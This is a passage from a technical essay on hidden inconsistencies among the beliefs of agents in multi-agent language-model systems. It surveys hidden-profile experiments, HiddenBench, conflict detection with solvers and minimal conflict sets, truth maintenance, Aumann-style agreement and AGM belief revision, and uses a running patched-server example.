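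The agents' choices also affected which worker read what. Figures that one worker found together may have been easier to connect in the first place. A better-controlled experiment would use the same evidence in every run and vary only which worker received each piece.

### Hidden profiles in people and models

Psychologists had used that design on people decades earlier. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. In one version, each student read only two of A's good points and all four of its bad ones, but all four of B's good points and only one of its bad ones. Each student therefore saw a stronger case for B than for A, although the group as a whole had everything it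 needed to prefer A. Researchers call this arrangement a hidden profile.

When every student read the full descriptions, 83% of the groups chose A. When the information was divided, only 18% did, even though the students knew their descriptions might differ. In the version just described, discussion increased support for B from 61% to 75%.

Stasser and Titus gave two reasons. People tend to argue for the candidate they already prefer, and a fact that everyone knows is more likely to come up. A simple calculation shows how strong the second effect can be. If each of n people who know a fact independently mentions it with probability r, then

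P(someone mentions it) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

With r = 0.3, a fact that all four members know has a probability of about 0.76 of coming up, compared with 0.3 for a fact that only one of them knows. The discussion will favour shared facts even if nobody is stubborn or trying to win.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) turned the design into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for language models. In one task, four agents choose where to go in an emergency. They all know that a bridge leads to West City, where hotels are ready. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, but together they suggest that it will soon flood. If the agents also assume that the bridge will stay open, then any two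 of these three beliefs can be true but not all three, as in the patched-server example.

HiddenBench measures whether a group reaches the decision that its combined facts support. It does not measure conflict detection, because the facts do not normally contradict one another. Across 15 models, single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time, and groups that had to pool them were right 30.1% of the time. The best group score was 67.1%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human groups had similar trouble on three of the tasks, scoring 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who started with all the facts.

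Li and colleagues then tried several remedies on 18 of the tasks.

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarised what the others had said after each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent shared one or two relevant facts and a reason to doubt the leading option, then weighed the evidence before voting | 80.0% | 72.7% |
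| Each agent's first message automatically included everything it knew | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could combine the facts once they had them, but they often didn't share what they knew or ask what others knew. Even when told to share everything, GPT-4.1 groups were right only 46.7% of the time in a separate test on three tasks. More discussion did not reliably help either. Accuracy was 23.3% after 15 rounds and 13.3% after 20.

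Li and colleagues also report that discussion helped larger groups less. It raised accuracy by 34.8 percentage points in groups of three and by 0.6 in groups of seven. But this is weak evidence that group size caused the difference, because groups of different sizes did different tasks, each of the larger sizes had only five tasks, and groups of six gained more than groups of five.

The benchmark also cannot show how often such failures happen in ordinary work, because most of its tasks were selected so that GPT-4.1 did well when given all the facts and badly when given only some of them. The models it tested are also now well behind the best, although the newer models in the document study still lost facts at the hand-off.

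The two studies' results seem to contradict each other when one agent has all the information. In HiddenBench the agent usually succeeded, but in the document study it usually missed the conflict. The difference is probably due to the amount of text. A HiddenBench agent has only a short list of facts and a specified decision to make, while an agent reviewing a company's documents sees a great many figures and has no particular reason to compare any two of them.

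### Full traces or summaries

If summaries lose facts, an obvious remedy is to let agents see each other's full traces (all their messages, tool calls and results). In June 2025, two companies published apparently opposite advice on consecutive days.

In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued for sharing full traces. In his example, a lead agent asks two workers to build a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One misunderstands and makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other makes a bird that moves incorrectly. Giving both workers the full task history would reduce such misunderstandings. But if they work at the same time, neither can see what the other is deciding, and they may still choose clashing styles. Yan therefore recommended a single agent that works through the task in order. He acknowledged that a very long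 task will not fit in one context window, and suggested using another model to compress the history, which he described as hard to get right.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) described a lead agent whose workers search separately and return condensed findings. This system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, which is easy to split up because workers can look up each board independently.

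Much of the gain may come from using more tokens. Anthropic found that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance on a test of web research. Its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with about four times for single agents. Zhang and colleagues kept token use roughly equal, so their teams lacked that advantage. Checking whether documents agree is work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and Anthropic said that multi-agent systems were a poor fit for such work.

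Neither company tested its advice against the other's, and the document study did not include full traces. The study's results support Yan's concern about what summaries leave out, but they do not show that full traces would solve the problem, since single agents with both figures in their context missed most of the conflicts. According to Anthropic's guide to context engineering, models recall information less accurately as their context grows, so a lead agent given full traces would have both figures but might still overlook them in the longer text.

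Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that some teams of agents now worked well at Cognition, as long as only one agent made changes and the others advised or criticized. In one such team, a reviewer paired with a coding agent finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, 58% of them severe. The pair worked best when they shared no context beforehand. Yan suggests that a short context helps the reviewer notice subtle problems, and that not knowing the original instructions lets it question them. These are the company's own figures, and it gives none for a reviewer that shared the coder's context.

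Yan recommends separation only in some cases. When a weaker model asks a stronger one for advice, he suggests passing along the weaker model's full context, because a partial account may mislead the stronger model. He also found that agents managing other agents assume their workers have information that the workers lack.

A reviewer can benefit from not seeing the author's reasoning, but it still needs the relevant facts. One compromise is to keep the facts where other agents can look them up. In Anthropic's system, worker agents can save their full output in files and send the lead agent a reference, which avoids passing everything through a series of summaries. The lead can then check the original figure without keeping every document in its context. However, a conflict that nobody has noticed won't prompt the lead to open the file.

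### What the team believes

Suppose one worker believes a company's revenue was $4 million, another believes it was $5 million, and the lead reports $4 million. Each agent's belief is clear, but the team's belief is less clear. It could depend on what most members believe, what they have jointly committed to, or what the lead reports.

Counting how many parts hold a belief works badly in the patched server example, because only one of the system's three parts has a view on each claim. If a group belief requires a majority of all the parts, the system believes nothing about the server, even though it is about to close the ticket. If only parts with an opinion count, the system believes all three incompatible claims.

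A group's majority opinions can be inconsistent even when every member's opinions are complete and consistent. Suppose three agents vote on the claims about the server.

| | The server is patched | If it is patched, it has restarted | The server has restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent B | yes | no | no |
| Agent C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority accepts two claims and rejects what follows from them, even though no agent contradicts itself. Counting votes also gives too much weight to copies. If nine instances read an old file and one reads the correction, the majority will believe the old file. Similarly, the groups in the hidden-profile experiments went wrong because the facts that everyone shared pointed to the wrong choice.

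The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued that a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body. A committee can therefore hold a position that some or even most of its members privately doubt, but those members should not contradict it when they speak for the committee.

Most teams of AI agents have no such commitment. The workers often cannot communicate, so they cannot agree on a position. A shared plan that every agent must follow comes closer, but obeying a developer's instruction is not obviously the same as making a commitment to the other agents. In the server example, the parts have made no agreement with each other, so on this account the system has no belief about whether the server is patched. It will still lift the network block, because one part believes the server is patched.

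The lead's report is the easiest of the three to check because it is a single text, and it is usually what the user reads and acts on. It reasonably represents what the system tells its user, but treating it as everything the team believes would make the team count as more consistent whenever the report left something out. With required delegation, the final report contained both conflicting figures in only 15.8% of the 438 cases in the document study. In the other cases, the team would count as free of the conflict, even though workers had often read both figures.

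A report can also differ from the beliefs behind the system's other actions. If the server example had a lead agent, it might write, "The server is patched and the ticket is closed." That report is internally consistent, but the log agent still believes that the server has not restarted, and the policy module still acts on its rule that patched servers have restarted.

### The bank and its tellers

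Courts face a similar problem when they have to decide what a company knew. In the First Circuit case *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), a customer named James McDonough withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984. Each time, he gave a single teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received the total in a lump sum. Banks had to report any cash transaction over $10,000, but the bank did not report these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

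The jury acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers but convicted the bank of wilfully failing to report, and the First Circuit upheld the conviction. According to LexPlug's short case summary, *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A*, a company can be guilty of a wilful violation based on its employees' collective knowledge. If one employee knew that the bank had to report such withdrawals and another knew that McDonough had made one, the bank would count as knowing both.

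None of the three accounts of group belief gives this result. Most of the bank's employees presumably did not know about McDonough's withdrawals. There was no sign of a joint commitment, and the trial judge directed an acquittal on the charge that the bank, the tellers and McDonough had conspired to hide the withdrawals. The bank's records, its nearest equivalent to a lead's report, listed each cheque separately.

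Collective knowledge is closer to distributed belief, but pooling what people actually know cannot produce a conflict, whereas pooling the beliefs of an AI system's parts can, as in the server example.

The bank case also does not prove that pooled knowledge is enough by itself to make a violation wilful, because LexPlug gives "flagrant organizational indifference" to legal duties as another possible basis for that finding. An individual teller may have known everything relevant despite the acquittals, since a jury must acquit whenever it has a reasonable doubt.

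The legal rule makes more sense as a way to assign responsibility than as a description of a mind. A company should not escape a duty just because it divided the relevant facts among its employees or, arguably, its AI agents. In the server example, the operator has all the information needed to discover that something is wrong. But the system closes the ticket because the security agent believes that the server is patched, and nothing the log agent believes affects that decision, so the pooled information does not explain it.

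## Finding conflicts that no part can see

To find the conflict about the patched server, a single program must receive all three beliefs. If agents pass on only summaries, they may leave out the claims that matter. The program also needs a shared vocabulary, so that "restarted" in one claim and "rebooted" in another count as the same event. It needs a record of where each claim came from, so that people can trace a conflict to its sources, and a way to test whether all the claims could be true together.

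### Why comparing pairs is not enough

The simplest test compares claims two at a time, but it would miss the conflict about the patched server, which takes all three beliefs.

Testing every group of three would find the conflict, but the number of groups grows quickly. A system with 1,000 claims has 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. At one second per test, the pairs would take about six days and the triples more than five years. Even then, the program would miss any conflict that appears only when four or more claims are taken together.

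Testing all the claims together avoids this, because the test fails if there is a conflict of any size. For claims built from simple facts with "and", "or", "not" and "if", the test checks whether some assignment of true and false to the facts makes every claim true. Two facts give four assignments, and 100 facts give about 1.3 × 10³⁰. This problem is NP-complete. A proposed assignment is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Programs called solvers often handle large practical problems well, though they still fail on some inputs.

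Grouping the claims by subject also reduces the work. If the 1,000 claims describe 100 servers, with ten claims about each, there are only 4,500 pairs and 12,000 triples to check within the groups. But the policy module's rule covers every patched server without naming any, so it would not belong to any one group. The program would have to add general rules like this to every group, or it would miss the conflict again.

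### Minimal conflict sets

A failed joint test shows that the 1,000 claims conflict, but not which of them are involved. To narrow this down, a program can look for a minimal conflict set, a set of claims that cannot all be true but becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. *Generalizing Redundancy in Propositional Logic* (2012) traces the term to Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faults. Researchers who build solvers usually call such a set a "minimal unsatisfiable subset".

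Suppose the server system also has a dashboard and a backup agent:

| Claim | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| A | Security agent | The server is patched. |
| B | Policy module | If the server is patched, it has restarted. |
| C | Log agent | The server has not restarted. |
| D | Dashboard | The server has restarted. |
| E | Backup agent | Last night's backup succeeded. |

A standard method, which *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (2026) calls shrinking, removes claims one at a time and tests what is left:

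1. Without A, the rest still conflict, because C contradicts D. Leave A out.
2. Without B, they still conflict. Leave B out.
3. Without C, only D and E remain, and they are consistent. Put C back.
4. Without E, C and D still conflict. Leave E out.
5. Without D, only C remains. Put D back.

The result is {C, D}. If the program had tried removing D first, it would have found {A, B, C} instead. Both sets are minimal, although one has two claims and the other has three.

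Making the whole collection consistent requires removing at least one claim from each conflict set. The minimal options are to remove C alone, A and D, or B and D. *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* (Kabir and Meel, 2025) works through four formulas with the same structure. Removing C would resolve both conflicts, so the log is a sensible place to start looking, but this doesn't show that the log is wrong. Choosing among the repairs is a separate problem.

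Shrinking needs only one test per claim, though each test may be slow. Finding every minimal conflict set can be much harder. If ten workers each name a different person as the winner of a seat on a four-seat committee, any four reports could be true together, but any five conflict, which gives 252 minimal conflict sets. With 20 workers and nine seats, there are 184,756. Kabir and Meel therefore aim to find as many sets as possible in the time available.

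### Recording the reasons for each belief

A list of conflicting claims is more useful if it also shows what each claim depends on. In 1979, Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, which keeps such a record. Another program draws conclusions, and the truth maintenance system stores the reasons for them and determines which claims to believe. De Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) summarises how it works.

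Doyle's system marks every claim as either in (believed) or out (not believed). A claim that is out is not necessarily believed to be false. A reason for a claim can list some claims that must be in and others that must be out. In the server example, the reasons might look like this:

| Claim | Must be in | Must be out |
|---|---|---|
| The server is patched. | The installer reported success. | The installation later failed. |
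| Patched servers have restarted. | The policy file contains this rule. | This patch is an exception. |
| The server has restarted. | The server is patched; patched servers have restarted. | – |
| The server has not restarted. | The log shows no restart. | The log has a gap. |
| Contradiction | The server has restarted; the server has not restarted. | – |

At first nothing supports the three claims in the last column, so they are out. Every claim in the first column is then in, including the contradiction. The system responds in four steps:

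1. It follows the reasons back from the contradiction to the beliefs that depend on something being out. These are its assumptions: that the server is patched, that patched servers have restarted, and that this server has not restarted.
2. It picks one of them as the culprit. Suppose it picks "The server has not restarted."
3. It adds a reason to believe "The log has a gap." This reason consists of the log's report and the other two assumptions.
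4. "The log has a gap" is now in, so "The server has not restarted" goes out, and so does the contradiction.

The system's beliefs are now consistent because it concluded that the log has a gap, but nobody has examined the log. If the security agent made the mistake, the system now holds two false beliefs instead of one.

De Kleer objected that a system like Doyle's can consider only one consistent set of beliefs at a time, which makes it difficult to compare two possible explanations, as people who diagnose faults often need to do. He had worked on programs for finding faults in electronic circuits. These programs assume that each component works, predict what the circuit should do, and compare the predictions with measurements. In a faulty circuit, at least one of the assumptions is false, so a contradiction is valuable evidence about which component has failed.

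His version keeps conflicting claims and labels each one with the sets of assumptions that support it. Let S be the assumption that the security agent is right about the patch, R that the policy module's rule is right, and L that the log agent is right. "The server is patched" gets the label {S}, "The server has restarted" gets {S, R}, and "The server has not restarted" gets {L}. The last two claims contradict each other, so the system records {S, R, L} as a "nogood", a combination of assumptions that cannot all be true. It draws no conclusions from any set of assumptions that contains a nogood, but it can still use every claim in the example. Anyone who plans to lift the network block because the server has restarted can see from the label that this conclusion depends on both S and R.

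A claim may have several sets of supporting assumptions. In de Kleer's example, the equation x + y = 1 holds under {A, B} or {B, C, D}, and x = 1 holds under {A, C} or {D, E}. The system has already recorded {A, B, E} as a nogood. To label the conclusion y = 0, it combines each set for the equation with each set for x = 1.

| Combination | Result | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} with {A, C} | {A, B, C} | Yes |
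| {A, B} with {D, E} | {A, B, D, E} | No, because it contains the nogood {A, B, E} |
| {B, C, D} with {A, C} | {A, B, C, D} | No, because {A, B, C} is already enough |
| {B, C, D} with {D, E} | {B, C, D, E} | Yes |

A thousand assumptions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, but de Kleer considered his method practical at that size because most conflicts involve only a few assumptions. A nogood with three assumptions rules out an eighth of all combinations.

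Neither system draws inferences itself. Both treat "The server is patched" as a symbol with no internal structure, and they record that it supports "The server has restarted" only when another program draws that inference. In the original server example no part ever does, so the record would contain no contradiction. Finding the conflict therefore requires a program that draws conclusions from the claims of different parts together, as well as a good history of each part's conclusions.

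### Knowledge bases joined by rules

Sometimes engineers cannot move all the claims into one program, perhaps because different organisations own the parts or because the parts use incompatible formats. Brewka and Eiter (2007), in *Equilibria in Heterogeneous Nonmonotonic Multi-Context Systems*, proposed a general framework for this situation. Each part, which they call a context, keeps its own knowledge base and its own logic. Bridge rules carry information between contexts by adding a claim to one context when other contexts contain or lack certain claims.

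The whole system is in equilibrium if every context can accept its beliefs after the bridge rules add information. If no equilibrium exists, the system is inconsistent.

Eiter, Fink and colleagues illustrate this with a hospital example in *Finding Explanations of Inconsistency in Multi-Context Systems* (2012). One context holds the patient's records, which show an allergy to strong antibiotics. A second holds the laboratory's findings of pneumonia on an X-ray and a certain marker in the blood. A third classifies diseases, and a fourth recommends treatment. Five bridge rules connect the contexts.

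| Rule | What it does |
|---|---|
| r1 | Passes the pneumonia finding to the disease classification |
| r2 | Passes the blood marker to the disease classification |
| r3 | Adds a need for antibiotics if the disease is bacterial |
| r4 | Adds a need for strong antibiotics if the disease is atypical pneumonia |
| r5 | Permits strong antibiotics if the records show no allergy to them |

Pneumonia with the marker counts as atypical pneumonia, a severe form, so r4 adds a need for strong antibiotics. The allergy stops r5 from permitting them. The treatment context then has no acceptable set of beliefs, so the system has no equilibrium.

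Eiter and colleagues explain the inconsistency in terms of the rules, not the data. Their explanation, ({r1, r2, r4}, {r5}), has two parts. The first contains the rules that together produce the conflict, and the second contains rules that could prevent it if they applied unconditionally. Rule r3 is in neither part because a need for some antibiotic is compatible with the allergy.

They also list the smallest changes that would restore consistency, which they call diagnoses. Removing r1 makes the system ignore the X-ray and recommend no treatment. Removing r2 or r4 leads to a weak antibiotic. Forcing r5 to apply leads to a strong antibiotic for a patient who is allergic to it. At least one of these changes could be dangerous, so Eiter and colleagues want a doctor to decide.

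Forcing r5 also shows how this framework differs from classical logic, where adding a claim to an inconsistent set can never make it consistent. It can here because some rules depend on the absence of information.

The framework finds a conflict only if bridge rules bring the conflicting information together. If the three parts of the server system had no bridge rules, each could accept its own beliefs, and the system would count as consistent. Suppose engineers add one rule that passes "patched" from the security agent to the policy module, and another that passes "restarted" from the policy module to the log agent. The log agent now receives a claim that contradicts its own. If it rejects contradictory sets of beliefs, the system no longer has an equilibrium, and the explanation of the inconsistency consists of the two new rules.

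An investigator may not be allowed to see inside every context. Eiter, Fink and Schüller (2011) showed how to approximate the explanations from partial knowledge, and studied which queries to choose when a context can be queried only a few times. This could help when two companies' agents work together but neither company will reveal its records.

### Translating sentences for a solver

Language models express most of their beliefs in sentences, so a program has to translate them into logic before a solver can check them. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this in a simulated city where three agents delivered food, medicine and security to different districts. Each agent wrote down its beliefs, the system translated them into a logic program, and the solver Clingo checked whether they were consistent. If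 they conflicted, the system searched for a minimal set of conflicting statements, and a language model explained the problem in ordinary language. The agent then had up to three attempts to revise its beliefs.

Clingo checked each agent's private beliefs separately, so this set-up could not detect a hidden inconsistency. In the server example, all three agents would pass the check. The same method could detect the inconsistency if the system pooled the agents' beliefs first.

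Kostka and Chudziak found mixed effects on performance, which they measured as the average health of the districts at the end of the simulation. GPT-4o did well with or without the extra reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved when agents wrote down both their own beliefs and their expectations about the other agents. Llama 3.1 8B did worse when the researchers added the checked beliefs to those expectations. All these models are old now. The experiment also turned on belief-writing and logical checking together, so we can't tell how much the solver contributed.

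Kostka and Chudziak found that vague language limited the checks. If an agent writes that a district's food is "running low", the translation has to supply a number or leave the claim vague. A wrong number could create a conflict that the agent never had, or hide a real one.

### Comparing agents while they work

*ExComm* (2026) describes a method in which a language model looks for conflicts directly, without formal logic. Several agents, usually four, work on the same problem in parallel, and each keeps a short document of the facts it has established. After every step, a checking module collects the documents and looks for claims that cannot all be true. It investigates each conflict with tools such as a Python interpreter and sends the result only to the agents involved. In one illustration, the agents need the largest two-digit number divisible by both 6 and 8. One agent finds 96, but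 another stops too early at 72. The module checks both numbers and reports that 96 is correct.

To find out how many errors such comparisons could reveal, the researchers examined the work of four Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agents that had not communicated with each other. Three language models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite itself, used reference solutions to identify the agents' errors. For each error, these models then checked what the other agents had established by the same step.

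| What the other agents had established | AIME (competition mathematics) | GAIA (questions that need web searches and files) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one had a different claim on the same point | 71.5% | 67.0% |
| All had made the same error | 5.6% | 13.6% |
| None had addressed the point | 22.9% | 19.4% |

The top row is the share of errors that comparing claims could in principle reveal, including cases where the other agent's claim was also wrong. The checking module has no reference solutions, so it will miss some of these conflicts and resolve others incorrectly.

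With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the full method raised the average share of errors that agents corrected before finishing from 18.5% to 38.7%. But the consistency check accounted for little of the improvement on the two sets of problems where the researchers added the components one at a time. On the 2024 AIME problems, agents working independently corrected 32.6% of their errors. Adding the consistency check and improving how agents used its results raised this to only 33.6%. Then adding a module that made agents try different approaches raised it to 50.6%. On the hardest GAIA questions, the corresponding figures were 9.7%, 13.3% and 25.6%.

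One explanation is that agents with different approaches make different mistakes, which gives the checker more conflicts to find. Another is that trying a different approach may fix errors without any comparison. The paper does not report a test of the second module alone, so its figures cannot separate these explanations.

Comparing agents cannot reveal an error they all share, because they agree on it. Suppose each of four agents independently gets 20% of its facts wrong. All four will be wrong about the same fact only 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴), and adding more agents would make this rarer. But if every agent copies its facts from a database in which 5% are wrong, they will all be wrong about that 5%, no matter how many agents there are. Copies of one model can also share a mistake from training. Agreement is better evidence when the agents use different sources and models.

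The figures from *ExComm* probably don't apply to teams that divide a task. Its agents all worked on the same problem, so they often reached the same question. When workers read different documents, more errors should fall into the bottom row, because no other worker will have made a claim about the same point. In the server example, none of the agents directly addresses another's claim, so a search for different answers to the same question would find nothing.

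### Wrong alarms and missing names

A checker can also report a conflict where none exists. An invoice may list a disk as 1 TB while Windows shows it as 931 GB, because Windows counts a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes and manufacturers count it as 10⁹. One agent may record that a server restarted at 23:30 on 4 December, universal time, and another that it restarted at 00:30 on 5 December, Oslo time, which is the same moment. Paraphrasing can also create a false conflict, for example if a translation renders "taken out of service" as a permanent shutdown when the author meant a short maintenance break.

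*ExComm* reports a case in which its checking module confused two units and wrongly changed a correct calculation. The method adds the module's findings to an agent's document without deleting the agent's own, so the correct calculation was still there for the agents to compare. They noticed the module's mistake and answered correctly.

Even a low rate of false alarms can be a serious problem in a large collection. Suppose 20 of the 499,500 pairs in the earlier example conflict, and a checker finds 18 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other pairs. It will produce about 500 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 29 will be real. People who have to investigate every alarm may soon start to ignore them.

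Differences in wording can also hide a conflict. Suppose a translator uses one symbol for "restarted" and another for "rebooted". The solver then receives these claims:

- The server is patched.
- If the server is patched, it has rebooted.
- The server has not restarted.

The solver finds these consistent because nothing connects rebooting with restarting. The same happens if the security agent calls the machine "web-03" and the log agent uses its network address. The solver then treats the name and the address as two machines, one patched and the other not restarted. De Kleer warned in 1986 that his system loses many of its advantages if the program stores two forms of the same claim as separate items.

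Developers can reduce both kinds of mistake by storing each claim in a fixed format, with an identifier for the object, a unit for every quantity, and a date and time zone. However, someone still has to decide whether "web-03" and the network address refer to the same machine, and may get it wrong.

The system can use de Kleer's labels to track this risk by treating "These two names refer to the same server" as another assumption, N. The nogood in the server example then becomes {S, R, L, N}. If an engineer finds that the names belong to different machines, the system can reject N and keep the other three assumptions, since no part was wrong about its own server.

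## Resolving conflicts between parts

Once a system finds a conflict like the one about the patched server, at least one part has to give up a belief. The parts could start by sharing their beliefs and then reconsidering them.

### Exchanging credences

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have a common prior, and their present credences in an event are common knowledge, then those credences are equal. Having a common prior means that they would have the same credences if neither had any private information. Something is common knowledge between them if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

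To prove this, let C be the smallest set of states of the world that the two agents commonly know to contain the true one. Agent A's possible information divides C into separate cells. A's credence in the event must be the same number, a, in every cell, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge. Its average over C is therefore a, so the probability of the event given C is a. The same argument with agent B's cells shows that this probability equals B's credence, b, so a = b.

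An example from Aumann's paper shows why the requirement of common knowledge matters. Four states, numbered 1 to 4, are equally likely, and two agents have credences in the event {1, 4}. Agent A can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and agent B can tell only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}. The true state is 1, so A's credence is 1/2 and B's is 1/3. Their credences differ even though each agent knows the other's. The credences are not common knowledge, because B thinks the state might be 3, and in that state A would not know whether B's credence was 1/3 or 1.

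Talking removes the difference. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, restate a result they proved in 1982 for agents with a common prior and a finite number of states. The agents take turns announcing their credences, and each rules out any state in which the other would have announced something different. They always reach agreement after finitely many turns. In Aumann's example it takes four announcements:

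| Speaker | Credence | Reason | What the listener learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | One of the two states in {1, 2} is in the event. | Nothing, since A would also announce 1/2 in states 3 and 4. |
| B | 1/3 | One of the three states in {1, 2, 3} is in the event. | The state is not 4, where B would announce 1. |
| A | 1/2 | A still considers states 1 and 2 possible. | The state is not 3, where A would now announce 0. |
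| B | 1/2 | B now considers only states 1 and 2 possible. | Nothing new. |

A announces the same number twice, but only the second announcement changes B's credence, because by then A has heard from B.

An exchange between perfectly rational agents can look strange from outside. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct one in which the agents announce the probabilities 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4. The agents seem to agree for four turns and then jump together to a different answer. Any finite sequence of announcements could come from two rational agents, provided that once one of them announces 0 or 1, every later announcement is the same. So we can't tell from a log of the conversation alone that the agents reasoned badly, or from a few rounds of agreement that they have finished.

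### Agreement that leaves evidence unused

Agents can also agree permanently without combining what they know. In an example adapted from *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022), two fair coins are flipped, and two agents each see a different coin and estimate the probability that the coins match. Each announces 1/2 whatever it sees, because the other coin is equally likely to be heads or tails. They agree at once and could repeat 1/2 forever. If either agent told the other how its coin landed, the other would know whether the coins match.

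With other kinds of evidence, the exchange loses no information. Suppose a server is equally likely to be running or not before any reports, and two monitors each report its status correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Both report that it is running. Agent A reads one monitor and announces a probability of 0.8. Agent B, who reads the other, infers what A's monitor reported and combines the two reports, which gives odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1. B announces 16/17, or about 0.94, and A then announces the same probability.

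Kong and Schoenebeck prove that agents who agree have in effect pooled their evidence if their private information is independent once the outcome is fixed, as the monitors' is. If each of n agents has at most ε of useful information left to add, all of them together have at most nε. The coins violate this bound because each coin alone provides no information about whether they match, but together they provide one bit. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, independently prove a similar result for evidence with diminishing returns, where each piece adds less when the others are already available. "Accuracy" in their title means closeness to the estimate the agents would reach by sharing everything, which can still be far from the facts if the shared evidence is misleading.

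In the HiddenBench emergency task, the facts about the low bridge and the dam are more like the coins than the monitors, since neither fact means much without the other. Agents that shared only their confidence in a route could easily agree on the wrong route.

A credence also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Aumann imagines two people who start with no idea how biased a coin is and each toss it in private. Someone who sees one head should give the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and so should someone who sees three heads and a tail. If one person hears "2/3" without knowing how many tosses the other made, they can't tell how far to adjust their own credence. Exchanging credences repeatedly would eventually bring the two to the same credence, but sharing their toss results would be quicker.

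### Where language models depart from the theory

Aumann's theorem assumes that nobody's information is false, and that assumption matters most here. His agents differ only because they have learned different truths, so, like the card players who read their cards correctly, they cannot have a hidden inconsistency. In the server example, at least one part believes something false, and the theorem does not show which one.

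The other assumptions are doubtful too. Instances of one model share weights, which is perhaps as close to a common prior as real agents get, but they can still form different estimates from the same file. Agents built on different models have priors that differ more. Each agent must also update correctly, but language models often use rules of thumb instead. To learn anything from an announcement of "1/3", the listener has to know what the speaker would have announced in every other state, but a worker rarely knows what documents another worker might have read. Finally, if one agent loses an announcement through compaction, it is no longer common knowledge.

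*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes a more practical approach, in which agents exchange answers and reasoning instead of credences. In one example, three agents answer a maths problem with 17, 17 and 13. After the agents read each other's reasoning, one corrects its mistake and changes its answer from 17 to 13, which makes 13 the majority. A system that stopped at the first majority would have returned the wrong answer, 17.

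In their protocol, Aegean, a leader collects answers from a majority of the agents, sends them to all the agents and asks for new ones. The leader accepts an answer only after enough agents have given it for enough rounds in a row, for example two agents for two rounds. Ruan and colleagues prove that later accepted answers are never worse than earlier ones. The proof assumes that an agent shown several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. It covers agents that stop responding, but not agents that break the protocol's rules.

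Ruan and colleagues tested the assumption by pairing a weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1. On AIME problems, the weak model's accuracy rose from 3% to 54.4% after it saw the strong model's work, while the strong model's rose from 70% to 72%. They count this as support, and it does show that weak models can learn from strong ones without making them less accurate. But if the assumption held for every problem, the weak model should have reached at least about 70%, so the proof does not strictly apply to these agents.

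Across four sets of test problems, Aegean was 1.2 to 20 times faster than the systems it was compared with, and its accuracy stayed within 2.5% of theirs. All the agents saw the same problem, so the tests show little about agents with different evidence, which would also have to share what they had found.

### Revising one body of belief

A part can also accept another part's claim and adjust its own beliefs to fit. The standard theory of how to do this comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and is known by their initials, AGM. It represents a believer's beliefs as a set of claims that includes everything those claims imply. Expansion adds a claim to the set without checking for conflicts. Contraction removes a claim, along with enough others that the rest no longer imply it. Revision adds a claim while keeping the set consistent, which can be done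 by contracting to remove the claim's denial and then expanding.

AGM require revision to meet several conditions, including these:

- The believer accepts the new claim.
- The result is consistent, unless the new claim contradicts itself.
- If the new claim fits the old beliefs, the believer simply adds it and keeps everything else.
- Two claims with the same meaning produce the same result, however they are worded.

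These conditions rule out some answers but can leave more than one. Suppose engineers merge the security agent and the policy module into one program, which concludes that the server has restarted. The log agent then reports that the server has not restarted. To accept the report, the program can give up the rule, its belief about the patch, or both. All three choices satisfy AGM's conditions, so the program needs another way to choose, such as a ranking of which beliefs to give up first.

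One common method keeps the worlds that differ from the old ones in the fewest facts. The program starts in world 11, where, as before, the first digit stands for patched and the second for restarted. World 10 changes one fact and world 00 changes two, so the program concludes that the server is patched but has not restarted. It therefore gives up the policy module's rule, however well supported the rule was. The method can't take that support into account because world 11 does not record that the rule was a separate belief.

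The order of messages also matters. If the program had started with the patch and the log report and learned the rule last, the same method would have kept the rule and left worlds 11 and 00 open. The method always keeps the last claim it receives, which is reasonable if that claim is a better or more recent observation. But the order in which several agents report may be arbitrary.

### Merging several bodies of belief

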